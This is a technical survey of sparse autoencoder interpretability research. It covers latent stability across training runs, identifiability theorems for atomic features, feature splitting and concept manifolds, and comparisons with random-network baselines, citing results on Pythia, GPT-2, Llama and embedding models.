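Training dozens of SAEs takes a lot of compute. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) tried to predict from a single run which latents would reappear. They trained TopK SAEs with 8,192 latents on a 512-dimensional layer of Pythia-70M, with three seeds for each setting. A latent counted as stable if it had a match in both other runs. The stable share was 64% at k = 64 and 56% at k = 128, but only 3% at k = 256. At that setting, k is half the number of dimensions, so sparsity hardly restricts the code, and only 21% of the latents were active often enough to analyse.

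At k = 64, a simple classifier using six statistics ranked a random stable latent above a random unstable one 87% of the time. The best single statistic was crowding, the average cosine between an atom and its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary, which reached 82%. Activation frequency alone reached 61%.

Crowded atoms reappeared more often than isolated ones, which surprised Lim and colleagues. They had expected that every run would find an isolated direction, but that runs could settle on different directions in a crowded region. They now suggest that crowded regions contain important concepts to which every run assigns latents, while isolated atoms may be accidents of initialization.

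Matched latents responded to the same tokens. Lim and colleagues checked this because an atom in a crowded region can easily have a neighbour with a cosine above 0.7, even if the two latents do different things. They compared when matched latents were active, and found a median correlation of 0.90 between a stable latent's activity and that of its match. For the second-best match, the median was at most 0.03.

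The classifier also worked on larger Pythia models without retraining, scoring 82% to 85%. On GPT-2 it scored 41%, worse than guessing, until Lim and colleagues rescaled the six statistics to fit that model, which raised the score to 77%.

### Unstable latents and shared subspaces

Gerasimov and colleagues propose that many latents are unstable because the same subspace can be described with different axes. If many factors lie in a subspace with few dimensions, different training runs can cover it with different atoms, much as different rotations of the factors fit the same test scores in factor analysis.

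Equally large sets of stable and unstable atoms differed in effective rank, a count of dimensions that gives little weight to directions the atoms barely use. Out of 768 dimensions, the unstable atoms effectively occupied about 450 to 500 and the stable ones about 620. The main directions of one run's unstable atoms captured a second run's unstable atoms almost as well as the second run's own main directions did.

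This overlap is less striking than it sounds, because a random 450-dimensional subspace would capture 59% of a typical vector's squared length. In a more convincing test, Gerasimov and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise unstable latents from the directions of their atoms in one run, then applied it to another run. Its F1 score was about 0.7 in both cases, whereas labelling every latent unstable would have scored about 0.2 or less. Unstable atoms therefore lie in a recognisable region of activation space, even though the individual atoms differ between runs.

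One experiment tested whether a shared subspace could cause instability, using a synthetic dictionary of 100 atoms in 32 dimensions. Eighty atoms pointed in generic directions, and the other 20 lay in a single plane. Each data vector was the sum of eight atoms, all with strength 1. TopK SAEs recovered the 80 generic atoms almost perfectly in every run, but latents for the 20 atoms in the plane had a reappearance rate of only about 0.25.

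The experiment shows that factors crowded into a few dimensions are hard to recover individually, but the low match rate of 0.25 doesn't quite fit the explanation. A cosine threshold of 0.7 allows an angle of about 45 degrees, so even three evenly spaced atoms in the plane would match a random direction in it three times out of four. Many of the learned atoms must therefore have pointed partly out of the plane, so the runs differed in more than their choice of axes within it.

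In this case the data also contained enough information to determine the true atoms, but the SAE failed to find them. Gerasimov and colleagues selected vectors on which exactly one unstable latent was active and subtracted the contributions of all the other latents. Each remainder was close to one of the 20 true atoms, and grouping the remainders into 20 clusters gave directions much closer to the true atoms than the SAE's own. This method requires knowing the number of atoms, so it would not work directly on a real network.

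### Stable atoms with unstable codes

A small example shows the idea behind Nelson and colleagues' proof that a fixed dictionary can leave the codes undetermined. The dictionary has four atoms of length 1: "French" at (1, 0), "poetry" at (0, 1), and two between them in the directions (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1). The point (1, 1) has one code with strength 1 on each of the first two atoms, and another with strength about 0.75 on each of the last two. Both codes use two active atoms and reconstruct the point exactly.

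The proof extends this to any k of at least 2 by adding k − 2 further atoms that both codes share and placing the rest of the dictionary in the subspace these atoms span. The proof allows negative strengths. For example, the point (1, 0) needs strengths of 1.49 and −0.75 on the two added atoms, so an SAE with nonnegative codes has fewer alternatives. The proof shows only that such dictionaries exist, so researchers have to measure whether trained dictionaries resemble them.

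Nelson and colleagues use their approximate version of the restricted isometry property, which covers only the atoms active on either of two observed inputs. To estimate it, they take the 2k latents with the largest encoder outputs for an input, sum the squared cosines between each latent's atom and the others in the set, and average the totals. Perpendicular atoms score 0, and 80 random atoms in 768 dimensions score about 0.10. On Pythia-160M, an ordinary TopK SAE with k = 40 scored 0.18.

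Nelson and colleagues then prove that if two SAEs meet this condition, reconstruct every input to within ε, and have codes that combine the atoms in sufficiently varied ways, their dictionaries and codes agree up to an error that shrinks to zero with ε. While checking the proof in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can verify, they found that one of their original assumptions was too weak and replaced it with a stronger one.

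The theorem applies only if the error ε is very small. With k = 40 and activations of length 1, the proof allows an error of at most about 0.007, even for perpendicular atoms, but a typical error on Pythia was about 0.41. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that real SAEs will agree, and their agreement is an experimental finding.

Nelson and colleagues' identifiable SAE combines negative codes with a penalty based on this measure, and a second version adds their five-step encoder. They compared runs by the average cosine of paired atoms and by the overlap of active latents (the number active in both runs divided by the number active in either).

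On the noiseless synthetic data with 4,096 true atoms, ordinary TopK SAEs had an average cosine of 0.61 and an overlap of 0.11. Allowing negative codes, which these data require, raised the figures to 0.94 and 0.49. When Nelson and colleagues kept those dictionaries but computed the codes with orthogonal matching pursuit, the overlap rose to 0.91, which again suggests that the one-step encoder was the obstacle. SAEs with the five-step encoder scored above 0.99 on both measures.

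The gains on real activations were much smaller and less even:

| SAE | Pythia-160M: error | Atom cosine | Active overlap | DINOv2: error | Atom cosine | Active overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.166 | 0.81 | 0.40 | 0.217 | 0.84 | 0.52 |
| Negative codes allowed | 0.177 | 0.87 | 0.63 | 0.235 | 0.86 | 0.52 |
| Penalty added | 0.179 | 0.86 | 0.53 | 0.237 | 0.85 | 0.59 |
| Five-step encoder added | 0.148 | 0.80 | 0.38 | 0.191 | 0.81 | 0.36 |

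An overlap of 0.40 means that two TopK runs shared about 23 of the 40 latents active on an input, even though their atoms had an average cosine similarity of 0.81. Two runs can therefore learn similar dictionaries but decompose the same input quite differently. This is compatible with Lim and colleagues' correlation of 0.90, because they examined only latents that had a match in every run.

On Pythia, allowing negative codes gave the main improvement, raising the agreement to about 31 of 40. The penalty lowered the measure it was designed to lower, from 0.18 to 0.11, close to the value for random atoms, but the overlap fell. On DINOv2, the penalty helped slightly. The five-step encoder gave the best reconstruction and the worst overlap on both networks, so a researcher who chose an SAE by its error alone would have picked the least reproducible of the four. Nelson and colleagues suspect that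 the remaining problem on real activations is mainly optimisation.

### Noise, competing bases or poor training

The instability has more than one cause, and stopping training too early accounts for some of it. In Gerasimov and colleagues' runs, the share of unstable latents fell as training continued, then levelled off at about 8% by 10 billion tokens. More training of the same kind would probably not remove the rest, and runs can stay stuck in different local optima however long they last.

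Gerasimov and colleagues assembled a dictionary from several runs, which helps to distinguish bad optima from near-ties. They pooled the atoms, dropped any with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to one already in the pool, and kept the 16,384 with the highest reappearance rates. After brief tuning on about 2 million tokens, this dictionary explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE. It did slightly better on two benchmark scores and slightly worse on two others. A dictionary of the least reproducible atoms did worse than an SAE trained from random weights on the same 2 million tokens.

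The pooled dictionary reconstructed the activations almost as well as ordinary runs did, so ordinary runs don't seem to be stuck in clearly worse solutions. This suggests that the objective barely distinguishes between reproducible and less reproducible dictionaries. During tuning, some atoms even moved towards directions that other runs seldom find, so those directions seem to reduce the error a little. Stability therefore has to come from something other than reconstruction error, such as pooling or the structural constraints that some SAEs impose.

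Competing bases for one subspace would produce near-ties of this kind, and so would too few latents, as in Song and colleagues' simulation with rare groups. One unstable GPT-2 latent responded to words starting with "wa", "por", "po" and similar letters, which looks as if several rare factors share a latent. Another run could group the same fragments differently and fit almost as well. Gerasimov and colleagues say their evidence does not show that every unstable latent comes from an ambiguous basis.

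A reproducible subspace does not rule out fitted noise either. In independent component analysis, the data determine the covariance of the Gaussian part but not its atoms. If the variation that no factor explains is stronger in some directions, every run may place spare atoms among those directions, but the atoms may differ from run to run. The unstable latents would then have weak effects and lie in a shared region, as Gerasimov and colleagues observed. Scoring the latents on hidden coordinates, as in masked training, could help separate fitted noise from factors that affect many coordinates.

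## Is there one true set of factors?

Two SAEs for the same network may disagree because each has found a different part of one true set of factors, or because no such set exists. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) argue that the set exists and call its members atomic features.

### The case for atomic features

Their argument has three premises:

- Activations are sparse sums. Every activation vector is exactly a sum of at most k atoms with nonnegative strengths, so x = Az without noise.
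- The atoms are well separated. For some constant γ above zero, ‖Av‖ ≥ γ‖v‖ for every v with at most 2k nonzero entries. This is the lower half of the restricted isometry property, and it implies a spark above 2k.
- The factors occur in rich combinations. Every set of k factors occurs, with strengths that vary too freely to fit into finitely many lower-dimensional subspaces.

Suppose another dictionary of m̂ well-separated atoms also reproduces every activation vector exactly, using at most k̂ atoms for each. Peng and colleagues prove that k̂ cannot be smaller than k. If m̂ = m and k̂ = k, this dictionary is the true one with its atoms in a different order. A dictionary with fewer than m atoms must use at least 2k of them on some input.

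As in Hillar and Sommer's proof, for any k true atoms, some set of k̂ rival atoms must span their whole subspace, so k̂ is at least k. We can link each true atom to the rival atoms that make it up. If k̂ is below 2k, any k true atoms are linked to fewer than 2k rival atoms in total. Separation also means that any group of up to 2k true atoms is linked to at least as many rival atoms as it has members. Under these two conditions, each true atom can be matched to a different rival atom, so the rival has at least m atoms.

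The concepts "French", "poetry" and "French poetry" illustrate what the theorem does and doesn't settle. If each input contains exactly one of the three, then m = 3 and k = 1. A dictionary with only "French" and "poetry" can also reproduce these inputs, but it needs 2k = 2 atoms for a French poem. Now suppose that French poems vary in how French and how poetic they are, and that these two strengths vary independently. The poems then fill the region between the two axes, so no dictionary can reproduce them with one atom at a time, and "French" and "poetry" are the true atoms. Whether "French poetry" is one factor or two therefore depends on whether the two strengths vary independently.

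When the atoms point in random directions, a smaller dictionary needs many more active atoms. In 3,072 dimensions, an alternative dictionary with 10% fewer atoms would need more than 300 active atoms on at least one input.

The theorem does not rule out other dictionaries that are at least as large as the true one and use more than k atoms. The pairs of atoms tilted away from a single true direction are an example. The theorem also doesn't apply to strict hierarchies such as "dog" and "Labrador", which break its premise of rich combinations. Peng and colleagues remark that a conclusion this strong could count as evidence against the premises.

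### What a small SAE should find

Most SAEs probably have fewer latents than there are factors. Peng and colleagues therefore prove what they call the recovery principle, which says that an SAE with m̂ latents finds the factors that are most common in its training data. It recovers factor i, in both direction and activity, if

pᵢ ≥ C·T(m̂)

where pᵢ is the share of inputs that contain the factor, T(m̂) is the sum of these shares over all factors beyond the m̂ most common, and C is a constant. The theorem assumes that the SAE uses the true k and comes within a constant factor of the lowest possible error. It also assumes that any two factors sometimes occur apart and that strengths vary over their full range.

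Their intuition comes from an analogy with vocabulary. Someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day could invent the word "sidewalktree". But they would then need a second word, "nosidewalk", to describe a tree on its own, so "tree" and "sidewalk" make a better small vocabulary.

The principle guarantees very little. If the factors' shares fall off as 1/i², the guaranteed number of factors grows only with the square root of m̂. The constant in the proof exceeds 10³⁰⁰⁰ for k = 32, so the proof gives no guarantee for real SAEs. In simulations, though, SAEs recovered far more of the true atoms than the theorem guarantees. The principle also leads to testable predictions: latents in a small SAE should reappear in every larger one, SAEs trained on different texts should share the factors that are common in both sets of texts, and a large enough SAE should have latents for both general and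 specific concepts.

The last prediction needs a separate theorem, since a hierarchy violates the assumption that any two factors sometimes occur apart. If the specific factor (2) never occurs without the general one (1), then for any λ of zero or more,

z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ = (z₁ + λz₂)a₁ + z₂(a₂ − λa₁)

so the data do not determine the direction of the specific atom. Both sides have the same latents active on the same inputs, however, and the theorem promises to recover only this activity. Feature absorption corresponds to a negative λ, which weakens "dog" whenever "Labrador" is active. The theorem excludes it by assuming that "dog" can be arbitrarily weak while "Labrador" is strong, so that any negative λ would make some code negative. That is a questionable assumption about dogs.

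Dorrell's proof that an optimal dictionary merges such hierarchies doesn't apply here, because it concerns the L1 penalty, while Peng and colleagues use TopK SAEs.

### Tests at nine sizes

They tested the predictions on Gemini Embedding 2 (3,072 dimensions) and Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B (4,096 dimensions), two text-embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents using about 90 million texts, and raised k from 32 to 128 as the SAEs grew. A latent counted as persistent if one-to-one matching paired it with a latent at a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in every larger SAE.

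In the SAEs with 4,096 latents, 73% of the Gemini latents and 69% of the Nemotron latents persisted through all five larger sizes. When the test required a correlation of 0.7 between the latents' activities instead, the figures were 60% and 66%. For Gemini, they also trained second seeds and versions of the smaller SAEs with k = 128:

| Latents | Partner in a second seed of the same size | Partner in every larger SAE | Partner in every larger SAE, starting from k = 128 |
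|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 91.8% | 59.2% | 43.2% |
| 4,096 | 87.0% | 72.6% | 58.7% |
| 32,768 | 54.5% | 48.5% | 39.3% |

An SAE with 32,768 latents agreed with both larger SAEs almost as much as with one of the same size trained from a different seed. Nearly half of its latents had no partner even in the SAE of the same size. The recovery principle would attribute these unmatched latents to factors too rare to learn reliably. Consistent with this, latents that activated more often were more likely to persist. In SAEs with 16,384 to 65,536 latents, a randomly chosen persistent latent activated more often than a randomly chosen non-persistent one 80% to 92% of the time.

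The simulations indicate roughly how much persistence to expect if the theory is right. When true atoms existed and the SAEs used the correct k, 94% to 96% of latents persisted by activity, even with a stricter cutoff of 0.8. Persistence in the real SAEs is well below that. The gap could be due to a wrong k or to a network in which only some concepts are atomic.

To see whether the data matter, Peng and colleagues trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on the full collection of texts and on four parts of it, split by whether the texts drew on Wikipedia and at random. Pairs of SAEs shared 26% to 59% of their latents, while pairs of principal component analyses shared at most 15% of their directions, and typically 1%. Principal components are a weak baseline, because components with similar variances rotate into one another when the data change slightly. SAEs trained on the same data with different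 seeds are a better one. They also disagreed on many latents, so much of the disagreement between datasets would probably have arisen on identical data.

Their hierarchies were the first letters and two-letter beginnings of words, the countries and continents of cities, and the biological classification of species. They chose the best latent for each category on half of the examples and scored it on the other half. At every level of each hierarchy, the average score was highest with 65,536 or 131,072 latents. Part of the gain may come from having more latents to choose from.

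The Gemini latent for words beginning with "a" is more informative, because the general concept was lost at middling sizes and then returned. At 512 latents, it was active on at least 88% of the test words beginning with "ah", "ab", "ap" and "as". At 2,048, it was still active on all the "ah" words but on only 24% to 39% of the others, which now had their own latents. At 131,072, it was active on at least 93% of the words in each group, and the specific latents existed alongside it.

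However, k was 32 in the two smaller SAEs and 128 in the largest. When the smaller SAEs also had k = 128, the dip disappeared. Peng and colleagues conclude that splitting may come mainly from too small a k, which agrees with Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's findings on SAEs that are too sparse. Because k differed, the return of the "a" latent is also not evidence that increasing SAE size alone restores lost concepts.

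The largest Gemini SAE contained 114,762 pairs of latents in which the general one was usually active when the narrower one was, such as "food" and "potatoes", or "jazz" and "John Coltrane". Complete absorption would have switched off the general latent in these cases, so a large TopK SAE can often avoid it.

If the factors belonged to human language rather than to one network, different networks should share them. About 11,000 of the 131,072 latents (8%) in the largest Gemini SAE matched a latent in the Nemotron SAE with an activity correlation of at least 0.7. That is far above chance, but most of the latents had no match that close.

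### Latents that come apart

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) look at changes in SAE size and draw the opposite conclusion. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique and complete and none of its units breaks down into smaller parts.

A method called stitching tests whether an SAE is complete by moving latents between SAEs of different sizes. In GPT-2 SAEs, adding a latent from a larger SAE to a smaller one sometimes lowered the error, because the smaller SAE had lacked that information. In other cases it raised the error, because the smaller SAE already had a similar latent and the reconstruction then included the same information twice. Of the 1,536 latents in one SAE, 657 had no close counterpart in an SAE with 768 latents. One of the 657 responded to the phrase "make sure", and its nearest counterparts had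 a cosine similarity of only about 0.3. Small SAEs are clearly incomplete, but the recovery principle also predicts this.

The main disagreement is over whether the latents of large SAEs have parts. Some latents in the larger SAEs each resembled several latents in a smaller one, which suggested that they were combinations. Leask and colleagues therefore trained a second SAE, a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 atoms of an existing one. The meta-SAE had 2,304 latents and used an average of four per atom. It represented the atom for Albert Einstein as a sum of latents for science, famous people, space, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given only descriptions of a latent's parts, the language model GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time.

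The meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance in the atoms, so the Einstein atom may also contain a component unique to it. An atom can also resemble a sum of others without being one. If a network has a separate factor for Einstein but stores it close to its factors for other scientists, a meta-SAE will find the direction they share and include it as a part of the Einstein atom.

Leask and colleagues argue that the sparsity penalty can make a larger SAE learn combinations of factors instead of the factors themselves. In their example, a network represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE has six latents, one for each colour and shape, and uses two for each picture. A larger SAE can have nine latents, one for each combination, and represent a blue square with the "blue square" latent alone. This is consistent with the theorem that no exact dictionary uses fewer active atoms than the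 true one, because the amounts of colour and shape are fixed in the example. Every blue square has the same amount of blue and of square, so all blue squares lie along one ray. If the two amounts varied independently, nine atoms used one at a time could not reproduce the pictures exactly.

Peng and colleagues accept that many latents are combinations, which they call molecules, but expect them to split into atoms in larger SAEs with a larger k. Suppose "pet", "cat" and "dog" have perpendicular atoms, and every cat or dog also activates "pet", always at strength 1. With one latent for the family, the best atom is (2·pet + cat + dog)/√6, which is active for both animals. With two latents, the best atoms are (pet + cat)/√2 and (pet + dog)/√2, and no latent is active for all pets. With three latents, the SAE can learn the true atoms.

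In this example, though, a third latent wouldn't help, because two already reconstruct every cat and dog exactly, with only one active at a time. A third would help only if the strengths of "pet" and "cat" varied separately, just as with blue squares and French poems.

Their SAEs do contain latents that behave like molecules. In the Gemini SAE with 4,096 latents, one latent was active on mathematical transforms, the Transformers films and electrical transformers. The SAE with 131,072 latents had separate latents for these. Among the latents for words beginning with "a", the median cosine between atoms fell from 0.14 at 32,768 latents to 0.01 at 131,072, as one would expect if the atoms had stopped sharing a part. But the larger SAE also had twice the k, and Peng and colleagues used its latents in place of the true atoms, though a still larger SAE might split those latents too.

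### A decomposition as a useful description

Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist. They suggest trying SAEs of several sizes and using whichever suits the task. For example, someone studying how a model handles science in general may want a "scientist" latent, while someone who wants to remove one person's name from its output needs an "Einstein" latent. Paulo and Belrose took a similar position after comparing SAEs trained with different random seeds.

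On this view, a decomposition is a summary of the activations, and it has no single correct number of factors, just as a map has no single correct scale. The errors of the GPT-2 SAEs are compatible with this view. As the number of latents grew from 768 to 98,304, the mean squared error fell at every doubling, from 2.72 to 1.14, while L0 stayed between 35 and 44. No size stood out as the point at which the SAE had found every factor. But a true set with a long tail of rare factors would produce the same smooth curve.

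The position is hard to refute because it predicts so little. It doesn't explain why so many latents reappear across sizes and datasets, though frequent patterns in the texts might be enough to explain this.

### Concepts on curved surfaces

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, doubt that a single direction is the right unit for many concepts. They ran Llama 3.1 8B on sentences that differed in one respect, such as the time and day of the week, and looked at the main directions in which the activations varied. The activations for days formed a circle, and those for years formed a helix. Moving an activation along these curves changed the model's predictions smoothly, for example from "Wednesday" to "Thursday", so the shapes affect what the model does.

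In their model, an activation vector is a sum of points, each from a different low-dimensional curve or surface (a manifold). An ordinary factor is the special case in which the manifold is a ray. An SAE can represent a manifold in several ways:

- In capture, a small fixed group of atoms reconstructs every point, with no more atoms than the dimensions the manifold spans. A circle needs two, if codes can be negative.
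- In tiling, each atom covers one region. If the regions hardly overlap, Bhalla and colleagues call the result shattering.
- In dilution, many redundant atoms with overlapping regions are active for each point, and no small group accounts for the whole manifold.

The set of factors is not unique when latents tile a continuous shape. Suppose points are spread evenly around a circle and an SAE represents each point with a single latent. Seven latents with evenly spaced directions then explain about 94% of the points' squared length. Rotating all seven directions by the same angle doesn't change that percentage, so the data don't favor any one position. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that this is why SAEs trained with different seeds learn different latents.

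A circle alone would not lower the usual match rate, because with seven atoms per run, every atom in one run is within 26 degrees of an atom in the other. Surfaces that span more dimensions are more likely to lower it, because the atoms that cover them can lie further apart.

To see when each outcome occurs, Bhalla and colleagues built synthetic data from sparse mixtures of 48 manifolds in 128 dimensions, including circles, spheres, helices and Möbius strips. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 latents on this data. The SAEs captured the manifolds best near k = 4. At lower k, they scattered each manifold across unrelated groups of latents, and at higher k they diluted it. The manifolds together needed about as many dimensions as the data had, so the test involved little superposition.

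Even without capture, they could group the latents by manifold afterwards, using the couplings from a fitted Ising model. This statistical model gives each pair of latents a positive coupling if the two tend to be active together and a negative one if they tend to exclude each other, after accounting for all the other latents.

Bhalla and colleagues trained five kinds of SAE on Llama, with 32,768 or 65,536 latents, and none captured the manifolds compactly. Reconstruction kept improving well after the number of latents exceeded the dimensions of the manifold, which suggests dilution. Individual latents were selective for particular days. Some latents for calendar years were active on years with the same last digit, and others tracked the decade. The Ising model again found groups for temperature, colour and political bias. It also found a group nobody had been looking for, which tracked uncertainty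 in scientific measurements. The researchers still regard such grouping as a workaround until better methods treat a manifold as one object, as block-sparse featurizers try to do.

They also compared different kinds of SAE. The atoms matched poorly, but the codes for points on a given manifold had very similar geometry. They conclude that SAEs have this geometry in common. Some of this agreement is unavoidable, because any code that reconstructs the points well has to preserve their arrangement.

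### Do curves count against atoms?

Peng and colleagues reply that a set of atoms can produce a curve. They picked twelve month-related latents from their largest Gemini SAE and plotted their strengths for the 366 days of the year, ignoring the atoms' directions. The dates still formed a curve, as did colours plotted using eight colour latents. So a curve in the activations doesn't rule out atoms, but it doesn't support them either, because twelve overlapping tiles would give the same plot.

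Their persistence results are more useful here if we compare latents by activity rather than direction. Tiles could look like atoms when compared by direction, because each of seven tiles on a circle would have a close neighbour in any finer tiling. But if a larger SAE cut the circle into 56 pieces, the activity of one piece would have a correlation of only about 0.35 with that of the original tile. In the 4,096-latent SAE, 60% to 66% of the latents kept a partner with an activity correlation of at least 0.7 in SAEs up to 32 times as large. So most of them cannot be tiles that keep getting finer, though they could be tiles that stopped splitting early.

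Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, examine when splitting would stop. They model training as choosing how many latents to give each factor. In the model, the i-th most common factor occurs in a share of inputs proportional to i^−(1+α), and the loss on a manifold with q latents is proportional to q^−β. If α is smaller than β, the number of factors found grows in proportion to the number of latents. If β is smaller, training lowers the loss most by continuing to tile the common manifolds, and the number of factors found grows only in proportion to the number of latents raised to the power (1 + β)/(1 + α). With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, a hundred times as many latents would find only about 25 times as many factors.

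A single manifold with a small β can cause an SAE to find far fewer factors than it has latents. In a simulation where the most common factor was such a manifold and all the others were simple on-off factors, an SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million factors.

Whether runaway tiling happens depends on the shape of the manifold. On hollow spheres in six to eight dimensions, the loss was still falling at 10,000 latents, with β around 0.05. When the distance from the centre also varied, between 0.5 and 2, the loss levelled off at about two latents per dimension, probably one for each direction along each axis. Michaud and colleagues consider varying distance more realistic and call it probably the best argument against runaway tiling.

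Michaud and colleagues also looked for the closely spaced atoms that fine tiling would produce. In SAEs for Gemma 2, few atoms had a cosine similarity close to 1 with a neighbour. In one SAE that had a small cluster of such atoms, the neighbours were dead latents. Very fine tiling therefore seems rare in those SAEs, but they leave open whether real SAEs waste latents on manifolds.

### Which premise fails, and how to find out

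Peng and colleagues' argument fails for a curved concept, however an SAE represents it. Any three atoms that tile a circle in a plane are linearly dependent, which violates the separation condition for every k of 2 or more. If exactly two atoms span the plane, both are active at almost every point, so they never occur in the separate combinations the theorem requires, and they can rotate freely within the plane. People who think concepts are manifolds can still agree that activations are sparse sums, with points on surfaces as the terms.

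The evidence from latents that split into other latents fits best with rejecting the assumption of rich combinations. If "blue" and "square" always occur in fixed proportions, "blue square" is as good a unit as its parts. Those who see a decomposition only as a useful description can instead reject the claim that activations are *exactly* sparse sums. If some error is acceptable, so are dictionaries of many sizes, and we can no longer use the theorem to choose between them.

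To check the proportions directly, researchers could collect inputs that contain both of two candidate factors, subtract what the other latents contribute, and plot the activations in the plane of the two atoms. If the points spread across the plane, the network has two factors, and a sparser dictionary that merges them must reconstruct the activations less accurately. If the points fall along one line, the data don't determine whether there are two factors or one. Training a meta-SAE on the atoms of Peng and colleagues' largest SAEs would also help. If those are true atoms, the meta-SAE should do little better on them than on random directions.

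For manifolds, the most informative test would be to compare where the boundaries between latents fall in different SAEs. Colour is a good case because hue varies continuously. If there are atomic colour factors, the boundaries should fall at the same hues across seeds, and should stay there when the SAE has more latents but the same k. If the latents instead tile the hues arbitrarily, the boundaries should shift from seed to seed, and each latent should cover a smaller range of hues as the SAE grows, at least until the loss levels off.

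All of these tests would have to use the same network. The evidence for atoms comes from models that embed whole texts, and the evidence for parts and manifolds comes mostly from the inner layers of GPT-2 and Llama, so both sides could be right about the networks they studied.

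## Comparing a decomposition with random baselines

Most evidence that SAE latents are meaningful is a score, such as how much variance they explain or how well a short description predicts their activity. A score supports that conclusion only if a decomposition without meaningful latents would score clearly lower. Researchers can check this with a null model, a deliberately meaningless version of the same analysis.

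Suppose a latent passes some test with probability 0.90 if it is meaningful and 0.87 if it isn't. A pass then multiplies the odds that the latent is meaningful by 0.90/0.87, or about 1.03, so it provides almost no evidence. If meaningless latents passed only 30% of the time, a pass would multiply the odds by 3.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found regions of its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The paper reports a similar result for language models, where a simple classifier could use the activations of a network with random weights to partly predict whether film reviews were positive.

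Researchers can randomise the network to test whether the latents depend on what the network learned, or randomise the SAE's dictionary to test whether they depend on what the SAE learned. They can also use more selective null models, such as a network with one block reset or a partly trained copy.

### SAEs on random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained network with four altered versions:

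- all weights redrawn at random, with the same mean and variance as in the trained network
- the same, but keeping the trained embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens)
- the network's original weights, before any training
- a control with trained weights but fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding, so that a word had a different vector every time it appeared

They then sampled 100 latents from each SAE and had a language model describe them. To score a description, they showed a language model texts with some tokens marked and asked it which marks matched where the latent was active. On the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and random networks overlapped, while the noise control scored close to chance. Explained variance was also much closer between the trained and random networks than between either network and the control.

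The description score was also insensitive to SAE quality. On Pythia-1B, an SAE with two latents per dimension and k = 4 reconstructed the activations much worse than the standard SAE, which had 64 latents per dimension and k = 32, but the two SAEs' descriptions scored about equally well.

Some differences remained. The random networks' description scores were relatively low on the smallest models, and the gap narrowed as the models grew. The latents also differed in how many tokens they responded to. Heap and colleagues measured this by the entropy

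−Σ pₜ·log pₜ

where pₜ is the share of a latent's activity that falls on token t, taken over the texts that activate it most. The entropy is zero if the latent responds to a single token. In trained networks it rose from layer to layer, but in random networks it stayed low. Only the trained networks had latents that responded to many different tokens and still had accurate descriptions.

The published latents from the random networks include some whose top examples all contained the same token, such as "Fest", "small" or "tasks". Commenters in an online discussion, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, argued that this probably explains the similar scores, because "active on this token" is the easiest kind of description to get right. They also pointed out that Anthropic had tried random weights in a one-layer model in 2023. Many of the resulting latents responded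 to single tokens, and its researchers could make little sense of the others.

Latents for single tokens are not errors, because the tokens really are factors of the input. If x = Az + e and a random layer multiplies x by a matrix W, the output is

Wx = (WA)z + We

which has the same code z and new atoms WA. A random linear layer therefore preserves sparse factors, as long as W doesn't squash their atoms together. Real networks are not linear, but Heap and colleagues found in toy experiments that small random networks can preserve this kind of structure and may even make data look sparser. They leave open which effect matters more in language models.

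Given their result, a good description score is not enough to conclude that the network *learned* a concept. The result doesn't show that SAEs find nothing more in trained networks than in random ones, as Heap and colleagues stress. Trained and random networks do differ on other measures, including the entropy above and the share of latents that reappear across seeds. Gerasimov and colleagues found that this share was much lower in a random copy of GPT-2.

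### A synthetic test with 3,200 factors

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, first tested SAEs on data with known factors. They drew 3,200 random atoms in 100 dimensions as the factors and switched each on independently, with an average of 20 active per vector, strengths around 1 and no noise. The SAEs had the correct number of latents and the correct average L0. A factor counted as recovered if some SAE atom had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it. The best match among 3,200 random atoms would have a similarity of about 0.35.

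When all 3,200 factors were equally common, the TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. The BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs each explained roughly 70% of the variance but recovered almost none of the factors; BatchTopK recovered three.

TopK's success shows that these data contained enough information to find the factors. This is consistent with the theory of independent component analysis, because the factors are independent and non-Gaussian and no two atoms lie along the same line. Non-uniqueness therefore doesn't explain why the other three methods failed. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's strict limit on the number of active latents per input leaves less room for alternative solutions.

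The cause could still be either the training or the objective. With 32 atoms per dimension, interference is so severe that dozens of inactive true atoms would have larger inner products with x than a typical active one. An SAE with the true dictionary could therefore reconstruct badly if its encoder relied on these inner products, and a wrong dictionary might suit its simple encoder better. Starting each SAE at the true dictionary would help to distinguish the two causes.

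*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) also suggests that the method matters. On a smaller synthetic problem, a classical algorithm that alternately improves the codes and the dictionary reached the same solution from a random start as from a trained SAE's dictionary. Its agreement with the true factors rose from 0.30 to 0.94 in about 50 rounds, compared with 0.87 for the TopK SAE's dictionary.

In Korznikov and colleagues' second data set, the most common factors were active in about 6% of inputs and the rarest in about three per million. All four SAEs explained 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the factors and the other three only 7% to 9%, almost all of them common ones.

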